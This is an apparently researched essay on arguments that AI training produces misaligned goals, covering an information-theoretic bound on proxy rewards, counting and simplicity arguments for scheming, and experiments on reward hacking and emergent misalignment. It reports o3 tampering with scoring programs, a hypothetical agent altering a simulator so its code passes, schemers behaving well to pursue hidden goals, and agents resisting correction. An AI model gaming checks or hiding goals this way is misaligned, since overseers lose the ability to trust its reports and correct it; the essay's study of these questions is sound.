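Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to convey about human preferences to make a very capable AI safe. In their model, an agent chooses a policy and the environment turns it into an outcome. A true reward function *T* scores each outcome between −1 and 1, according to the designer's preferences. The agent instead maximises a proxy reward function *P*. The designer might write *P* by hand or train a neural network on people's choices, but must fix it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything relevant about that environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

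Both functions score outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The results therefore don't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating human actions.

The paper measures the quality of the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward, I(*T*; *P*), which is the number of bits the proxy reveals about what the designer wants. If the proxy depends on the designer's preferences only through a *k*-bit message from the designer to the agent, then *k* must be at least I(*T*; *P*). If the proxy would have been the same whatever the designer wanted, I(*T*; *P*) is zero.

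Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. One is that of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network with random settings falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They call the best average result an uninformed policy can achieve the "contemporary value", and use it to represent the world before anyone deploys the AI.

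An uninformed reward function also contains no information about what people want, but here the agent knows its environment perfectly. The paper's example is a superintelligent robot that maximises the score a random, untrained network gives to its camera images. It would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. The "primordial value" is the best average result from an uninformed reward function, and is taken to be close to zero. An AI is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold between the primordial and contemporary values.

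An arbitrary goal is then simply a proxy with zero bits, and a misspecified objective is one with some bits but too few:

| Bits about human preferences in the AI's objective | What this means | Result for a fully capable agent in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The goal has no connection to human values | Catastrophe |
| More than 0 but below the bound | The objective captures human values in part | Catastrophe |
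| At or above the bound | The objective captures a great deal | Safety is possible but not certain |

They illustrate the middle row with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer power outages and code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds for those shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout, even though the objective contained information about what the company wanted. Random changes to the code would have done far less damage, because nobody would have accepted them.

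The main theorem puts a lower limit on the bits that a safe proxy needs:

I(*T*; *P*) ≥ (1/*a*) × D(*v*, *q*), where

D(*v*, *q*) = *v* log<sub>2</sub>(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*)).

In this formula, *v* is the safety threshold, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under an uninformed reward function. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The attainability *a* is the highest of these chances.

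A simple case in the paper shows why the formula divides by *a*. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 1,000 is safe and the rest are worthless, so *q* here is just the share of safe outcomes. The agent will choose whichever achievable outcome the proxy rates highest. For that outcome to be safe at least half the time, by the formula, the proxy needs about 4 bits for a single group. But the designer has to prepare for all million groups, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

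Other numbers give very different answers. With the threshold at one half throughout, the minimum is:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability 1 in 10 | Attainability 1 in a million | Attainability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 bits | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 90 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> | 0.6 megabytes | 62 gigabytes | 62 terabytes |

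Yudkowsky's illustrative figure of 13,333 bits for a description of what people want would exceed the bound in two of these cases and be far below it in the others. The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to the real world.

Marklund and colleagues think that the requirement would be too large to meet in practice. In the coding example, an outcome is a whole history of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular history is very unlikely to be achievable, so the designer might need to specify millions or billions of alternatives. However, the formula depends on the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to specify one exactly. Sending a person somewhere in France takes much less information than sending them to a particular address there. The requirement is therefore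 much smaller if a large share of histories would be acceptable.

### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem shows that if zero bits would be catastrophic, a modest number of bits may be too. It does not prove that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues assume a gap between the primordial and contemporary values, and support this assumption with the example of the robot and its camera images. In the simple case with the million groups, they build in the gap by making a random policy safe more often than a random outcome.

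That conclusion relies on another strong assumption, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that people would hate one future in which everybody is dead wouldn't help us predict whether they would hate another such future. Real preferences about different outcomes are related, so a person who says they want people to stay alive rules out an enormous number of outcomes in a few words.

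A further theorem allows for some of this by sorting outcomes into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, while different categories remain independent. The same bound applies, except that *a* is now the probability that an agent could achieve at least one outcome in a given category. The paper's argument that *a* might stay just as small assumes that the outcomes in a category are achievable or unachievable together. But a capable agent could almost certainly achieve some outcome in a category as broad as "everyone is alive and free". With *a* close to 1, the bound drops to a handful of bits in the upper rows of the table. A handful of bits might still not be enough, since the bound is only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer show that safety was out of reach.

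The argument then depends on whether such broad categories have roughly uniform value. If values are fragile, they don't. For example, "everyone is alive" includes a future in which everyone is alive but drugged and in storage, and a designer who rewarded the whole category might get that future. The categories would therefore have to be narrow, which would make *a* small again and the bound large. So the theorem cannot establish value fragility for anyone who doubts it, because its strong conclusion depends on a very similar assumption.

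The model also fixes the objective in advance, whereas developers revise theirs all the time. Marklund and colleagues accept that this is not the best approach, and that an agent might do better by learning what the designer wants from feedback, questions or its surroundings. They point out that a designer can usually patch a failure after finding it, but that nobody could list all the possible failures in advance.

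Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can work in their model. In the earlier example, a person who watched the robot could stop it when the split reached 5 and 5. More generally, people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the features they currently care about most. The proof requires that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and that it doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the robot might destroy a huge amount of *b* for a tiny increase in *a*, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

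They add that the robot must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. The results about shutdown are relevant here because most rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, and a misstated reward function can easily be one of them. An agent with such an objective would have a reason to prevent the correction that would have made the mistake harmless. The two kinds of theorem make a stronger case together than either does alone, but the combined case depends on the assumptions of both.

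The bound also applies only to an agent that optimises its proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can do better, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. A limited agent starts from a mixture of harmless uninformed policies, and moves to the mixture that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting mixture).

λ is the optimisation pressure, and the distance is the same type as D in the main theorem. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that many bits and some positive λ give a better average result than the contemporary value. This requires only that the policies and outcomes are finite in number and that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

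The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely random noise, with a faint trace of the true reward. On average, the trace points in the right direction, so optimizing the proxy by a small enough amount does some good. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization is safe, and the benefit could be minute. It is also only guaranteed to hold for at least one proxy, so a developer can't assume that it covers theirs.

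The paper's abstract extends the results to any objective that modern AI development produces, but this claim is about objectives, and systems trained on them may behave differently. Developers typically stop training and deploy a system with fixed settings. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective, and they leave the question of when it would behave as if it were to future work.

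If a trained system does pursue outcomes, the bits that matter are those in its learned goal. A company might put gigabytes of information about human preferences into the specified objective and still get a system whose learned goal contains hardly any of it. Or the learned goal might contain more of this information than the objective, because the system had already learned a great deal about people from their writing.

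## Arguments about which goals training produces

Proponents of the arbitrary-goal version of the argument need to explain why systems that learned from human writing and feedback should be expected to have non-human goals. They have mostly argued from an analogy with evolution, from the number of goals an AI could have, and from how simple those goals are. Critics reply that a system trained on people's words will probably be somewhat like people.

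### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex, sweet food and the company of friends, and who often use contraception. People have known what natural selection favours for well over a century, and knowing this has not made them want it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an analogy for AI training in their 2025 book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the book's thesis is that if developers keep using methods like today's, they will create alien minds with preferences very different from ours. They complain that the book offers an extended metaphor and no theory that data could refute.

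The analogy with natural selection is an argument for the arbitrary-goal version because it doesn't depend on anyone misstating a goal. Yudkowsky has stressed that natural selection applied a simple and exact criterion, and that people still did not end up pursuing it. If training works the same way, a perfect statement of human values would not be enough to make an AI pursue them.

But training a network differs from natural selection. Selection acts on genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, and people then learn much of what they care about during their lives. Training repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to how it behaves. A child's upbringing may be a closer comparison. Many people brought up to be honest come to value honesty for its own sake, while others learn only to avoid getting caught.

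Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it. Selection had to work through things they could notice, such as hunger and attraction. A language model, by contrast, already has concepts of honesty and human welfare when developers begin to fine-tune it.

Developers who foresee a new situation can also simulate it and train the AI on the results, whereas natural selection could not adapt people to contraceptives before anyone had invented them. The hardest situation to simulate is a chance to take over, because nobody can safely offer a real one and a capable AI might recognise a fake.

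These differences make human evolution a poor guide to how often training will go wrong. Training could still go wrong, though, because it rewards good behaviour whatever the motive behind it. Yudkowsky accepts that training might instil preferences much faster than natural selection did. He thinks the result could be an AI whose goals are far more complicated than human ones.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, draw a more hopeful lesson from evolution. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. The frog could be described as aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, both aims catch the same food, so natural selection cannot favor one over the other. Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no hidden fact about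 what the frog is really aiming at. They think evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations frogs are likely to meet, and that AI training has the same, fairly easy task.

This answer works as long as the situations stay the same. "The frog snaps at flies" and "the frog snaps at small dark objects" predict the same behaviour until someone scatters black pellets around the pond. Contraception similarly separated people's desire for sex from reproduction. An AI that becomes able to overpower its developers is also in a new situation, so its behaviour there matters even if its "real" goal is only a convenient summary.

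### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument starts from the number of goals an AI could have. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general pattern: if a set contains many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favours the Ys, something drawn from the set will probably be an X. Here the Xs are goals incompatible with human survival, and the Ys are goals compatible with it.

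Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* applies this pattern to schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can later pursue a long-term goal their developers did not intend. Bostrom's pi calculator would be one. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and Carlsmith writes that, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

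Belrose and Pope answer this argument with a parody. There are vastly more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right, so the same reasoning implies that networks should nearly always overfit, which means memorising their training examples and giving wrong answers to new ones.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits, and the share of those that also get at least half of the other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on the task learn to do sums that were not among the examples. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so bad solutions do exist, but ordinary training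 passes close to them without ending up at them.

According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50% chance. The principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair, but nobody has designed training to make every goal equally likely.

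Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a further reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves "substantive weight". He defended this version in a reply to Belrose and Pope with an example. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to guess that he had Chinese food. That guess should change quickly if we learn that he loves Mexican food, but not much if we learn that a similar guess about his other hobbies was wrong. Carlsmith also thinks it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had evidence about it.

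Networks' success on new sums is less direct evidence against scheming than against overfitting. An overfitted network fails on unseen problems, but a schemer would solve them because it aims to look good there too.

In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued that the count should be of settings of a network's adjustable numbers, not of functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. Another reader explained why it might still predict bad goals. There are many possible goals besides helpfulness, and a design that pursues whatever goal is stored in a certain slot is shorter to describe than one that also specifies which goal to store there.

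On this account, training data can rule out a wrong way of adding, but it cannot rule out a wrong goal if the AI is clever enough to behave well in order to further that goal. The same reader conceded that if an AI cannot yet scheme, or does not in fact reason that way, counting goals provides hardly any evidence of catastrophe. The reader was not sure that the argument was a good way to think about current language models.

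The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the broader claim that an AI might pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." A critic in the same discussion objected that this reasoning would also rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow unfamiliar instructions, all of which work. The critic also asked what counting the possibilities adds once people weight them by how likely training is to produce them. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%.

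This last objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and defenders of the corrected count largely accept it, since they too want to weigh goals by what training favours. -- 

The remaining dispute is over what training favours. Belrose and Pope think the known tendencies of neural networks count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions in which small changes to the input produce small changes in the output, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. They are very confident, given that their estimate rests on general tendencies that nobody has measured in systems able to scheme.

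### Simpler than what?

Barnett's criticism of MIRI, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, relied on GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes. One reply to his post granted that a better understanding of the world makes human values easier to "point to", meaning that an AI needs less extra information to adopt them as its goal. But the same understanding also makes rival goals easier to point to. If training favours simple goals, whether an AI adopts human values depends on how simple they are compared with the rivals.

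Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training selects it:

| The AI's understanding of the world | Bits to point to human values | Bits to point to a rival goal | Odds in favour of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10,000 | 9,990 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Good, with both descriptions 9,900 bits shorter | 100 | 90 | 1,024 to 1 |
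| Good, with both descriptions 99% shorter | 100 | 99.9 | 1.07 to 1 |

In the second row, human values are 100 times easier to describe, but the odds are unchanged. In the third, the gap in length has shrunk along with the descriptions, so the rival has almost no advantage. The reply is only that the relative difficulty need not improve. That is true, but it is no reason to expect the second row rather than the third. Even in the third row, a million rivals with descriptions of the same length would together be far more likely than human values, provided that they could not be distinguished by their behaviour in training.

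The reply also suggests that a language model might end up with the goal of pure prediction, which seems easier to point to than human values, but says it is unclear whether prediction is also simpler than a schemer's goal.

Calculating any of this requires a measure of simplicity. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of Carlsmith's 2023 report, examines the measure that Hubinger uses, which is how long a program would be if it did what the network does and were written in a language such as Python. The length depends on the language. If the language had a built-in command for "be honest", honesty would be a very short program. Training on human writing constantly requires the concept of honesty, so a network trained this way may well have something like a built-in command for it, but the training probably requires many other concepts just as often.

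Scheming also takes extra work. A schemer has to keep track of what is true, what its developers believe and when to behave well, while an honest system can skip most of this. Carlsmith thinks this extra work probably matters more than any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

### Compression towards extreme goals

In 2024, Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning, gave a different argument based on simplicity. He was trying to reconstruct why Yudkowsky expects squiggles, the tiny worthless structures that replaced paperclips in Yudkowsky's example, and said he did not necessarily endorse the result.

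Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. A person who recognises a cat in a picture no longer has to remember every pixel, and a scientific law replaces a long list of observations. If more intelligent systems compress everything they represent, they will compress their goals too.

He then asks which goals are simplest. One kind is a goal that an AI can score by checking many small parts separately and adding up the results. For example, an AI could check whether a speck of matter contains a squiggle and add one to the total, but nobody can measure the freedom or justice in a speck. A goal that applies everywhere may also be simpler than one limited to a particular room, because "room" is a human concept with many borderline cases. Together, these features describe an AI that wants as many squiggles as possible everywhere.

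Training may not prevent this. An AI that started making squiggles would lose reward, but a schemer behaves well whatever its final goal is. Its goal could therefore drift towards something simpler without any change in behaviour for training to correct.

Ngo compares the process to how some philosophers begin with ordinary moral views and simplify them until only pleasure matters. The most extreme would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. But one reader pointed out that few philosophers hold this view, and that even those who do usually still care about their families and music.

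Ngo raised several objections himself. Compressed knowledge can be slow to use. For example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution can explain many facts about animals, but still needs to remember the facts. An AI would also have a reason to stop its goals from drifting, because a future version with different goals would not pursue its present ones. Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals as a convergent instrumental goal, so the thesis that implies a squiggle-maker would be dangerous also implies that an AI with other goals would have a reason to avoid becoming one.

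Another reader objected that a goal can become easier to represent without changing. An AI that wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten might later learn the concept of an even number. It could then describe its goal more briefly, but it would still pick the same numbers. Ngo replied that some goals cannot stay the same when concepts change. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of a flat Earth, and then learned that the Earth is round, would have to choose a new goal, such as going to the poles or into space. Both kinds of change seem possible, but only the second could turn a concern for people into a desire for squiggles.

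When asked in the comments how likely squiggles were, Yudkowsky guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them. He said he had never considered the question before and could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. If the factor of a hundred applies to the odds, the range runs from about 0.3% to 97%, so the estimate shows little more than that he takes the possibility seriously. He added that his argument does not depend on squiggles being small or simple, and that it would work equally well with giant mechanical clocks.

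### Characters learned from people

The opposing view is that a language model gets its motives, like its knowledge, from human writing. That writing is full of characters who want things, and a model has to learn how they behave in order to predict the text. Later training makes it act consistently like one of them, such as a helpful assistant. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pursued this idea in their 2026 work on personas, the characters a model can take on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in a January 2026 essay to treating power-seeking as inevitable.

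Belrose and Pope hold a similar view about goals in general. They think training makes nearly all AIs, including those trained by reinforcement learning, imitate some set of examples. If the examples show someone pursuing a goal, one can usefully describe the resulting AI as pursuing a similar goal. They admit that the examples may show many conflicting goals, and that nobody knows which of these the AI would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

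If this is right, an AI's goals are not drawn from the enormous space that the counting argument assumes. Most possible goals, such as covering the galaxy in squiggles, rarely motivate anyone in human writing. An AI with a human-like mixture of motives might also have scruples like those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

A human-like manner need not come with human-like goals, though. A model trained on all kinds of writing can imitate both honest and dishonest people, and this ability does not show what goals, if any, the model has. Defenders of the arbitrary-goal version sometimes compare a language model to an alien actress who plays human parts for reasons of her own. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post doubted that GPT-4 contained much of an actress, because the model seemed to need most of its capacity to produce coherent text. That reason would weaken as models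 gained spare capacity.

The characters an AI learns from human writing could also be dangerous, since that writing contains plenty of ambition and deceit as well as kindness. Moreover, developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, where a solution earns reward even if no decent person would have chosen it. The more of this training a model receives, the less those characters may help us predict its eventual goals.

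Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He argues that if a tangle of alien drives lies behind the good behaviour of current AIs, those drives have already produced fairly safe behaviour in many situations outside training. He finds it plausible that similar tangles could do at least as well in more powerful systems.

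## Experiments on language models and other trained agents

Nobody can read a system's goal from its billions of adjustable numbers, so researchers look for it indirectly. They ask a model what people want and check whether it does that, retrain it on unusual data and see what else changes, or make it choose between many pairs of outcomes. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than today's best, and hardly any had a chance to take control of anything. The experiments still test two steps in the argument: whether a system that understands people acts on that understanding, and whether training produces goals that nobody specified.

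### Knowing what people want and doing it

Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Schramowski and colleagues as evidence that language models consistently understand morality well. He agrees with the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that this understanding makes the models much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

Older systems had no such understanding. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and put a bucket over its head. Another agent's designers wanted it to place a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It stood the red brick on end instead. If these agents failed only because they didn't understand what their designers wanted, a system that did understand should not behave this way.

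*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave several models programming and AI-research tasks that a program scored automatically, and some of the models manipulated the scoring instead of doing the work. For example, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer time it properly. On a programming contest problem, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported a perfect result.

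Reward hacking was much more common on some tasks than on others. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

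METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted, so it did not show the same awareness in every case.

METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 on each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

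An answer o3 gives afterwards does not prove that it was considering the user's wishes when it cheated. Some evidence of what o3 was doing at the time comes from OpenAI, which ran a classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries and shared o3's private reasoning from 25 of them with METR. The reasoning in the flagged cases closely matched the cheating strategies described in o3's output. This shows that the cheating was not accidental, but it does not show that o3 had considered the user's objection and dismissed it.

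Even so, o3 exploited a flaw in its specified objective, the scoring program, although it could say that the user would object. This supports an updated version of the misspecified-values argument, in which developers score work in a flawed way and the system's understanding of people does not correct the flaw.

The result does not point to an alien final goal, because at least three explanations fit it:

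- Training on automatically scored tasks reinforced a habit of attacking the scorer.
- The model wants high scores for their own sake.
- The model is a schemer, and cheats because high scores protect its real goal.

METR observes that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, which would be enough to produce the habit of cheating. The third explanation fits least well, because o3 described its cheating openly and a system protecting a hidden goal would have had a reason to conceal it. METR also says a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

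### From keys to language models

Goal misgeneralisation can happen without a flaw in the reward, so it is more relevant to the arbitrary-goal version of the argument. The key-collecting agent that Ngo and colleagues cite comes from a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues. In another 2022 experiment, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

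These agents were small and knew nothing beyond their games. Thorstad argues that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to make such mistakes, because its wider experience leaves fewer situations where its goals can go wrong. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be wrong. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that the game rewarded opened chests and that hoarding keys would be counterproductive.

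The first part of this argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because o3 could also explain what was wrong with its plan and still carried it out. Thorstad is right, though, that no existing example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to showing a system that would disempower humanity. The game experiments also don't show how often a correct reward produces the wrong goal in a system that already has the right concepts.

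### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. They found that the new model wrote insecure code but also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

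*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. Since the educational examples also contained insecure code, the code alone did not cause the effect. One explanation is that the model responded to what the examples implied about the assistant, since someone who secretly gives a user insecure code is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a lesson.

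The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Later studies produced the same kind of change by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. Reward hacking is the trigger that matters most to the debate between the two versions of the argument. Taylor and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that broad misalignment also arose when a model learned to reward hack in production reinforcement learning,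 the kind companies use to train the models they release.

Anthropic's result connects the two versions of the argument. It starts with a flaw in the specified objective, a scorer that the model can cheat, but the model also learns things that nobody specified, beyond how to exploit the flaw. A model can find the hacks itself, without developers choosing harmful examples, so this is closer to what might happen by default than fine-tuning on insecure code is. However, Schreiber and Goldstein note that Taylor and colleagues found the effect weak or absent in two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

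#### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed their trust. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but after fine-tuning on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

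Another AI system scored each completion from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted human values. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, in two training runs that differed only in their random starting point:

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
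| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

GPT-4o showed the effect on all six tests, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both runs. Those two have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 13 models the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). This trend is worrying, although with so few models, the largest ones could account for much of the correlation.

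Schreiber and Goldstein's main finding is more encouraging, because the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of overtraining. However, their full training run was a single pass through 5,400 examples, which is not an unusual amount. A developer would also have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

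*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about these results. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of a difference in answer length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A model that switches so easily does not seem to have a firmly held goal, let alone one it protects from further training.

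#### A villain or a local change

One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens the bad characters among those a model has learned from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for those characters inside four open models. They found patterns of internal activity that became stronger during fine-tuning on misaligned data, some of them connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Weakening them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

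They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Apparently, training on text about villains was not enough, and the model had to be trained to answer like one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and used the original model's internal activity to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between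 distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Models told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Insecure code often produced an internal change unlike the one produced by bad medical advice. In one model, using the change from insecure code to try to cancel the one from medical advice made misalignment worse.

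These two accounts may be partly compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen villain-like behaviour mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. On either account, the model drew on patterns it had already learned from human writing, and training did not pick a goal at random from the enormous space that the counting argument assumes. This counts against expecting squiggles, but it is not much comfort. A capable system that acted consistently like a villain could count harming people as a benefit, whereas the AI with an arbitrary goal in the earlier comparison of coexistence and takeover merely gives that harm no weight.

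It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment involves a goal at all. Domingues and colleagues built a 3,202-item test that separately scores eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous content, hostility to humans, made-up facts and flattery. They ran it on eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. One model might become hostile to people while another mostly invents facts, and only the hostility looks much like a new goal.

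### Whether models have consistent preferences

The arbitrary-goal version of the argument requires an AI that pursues its goals fairly consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough for this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

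From the answers they estimated a utility for every outcome, treating each as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The predicted probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the model doesn't have consistent preferences.

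Larger models' answers fitted this description better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

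Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of instrumental value. They gave the models two-step scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on a starting point matched the value of the results that were likely to follow. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, this pattern disappeared.

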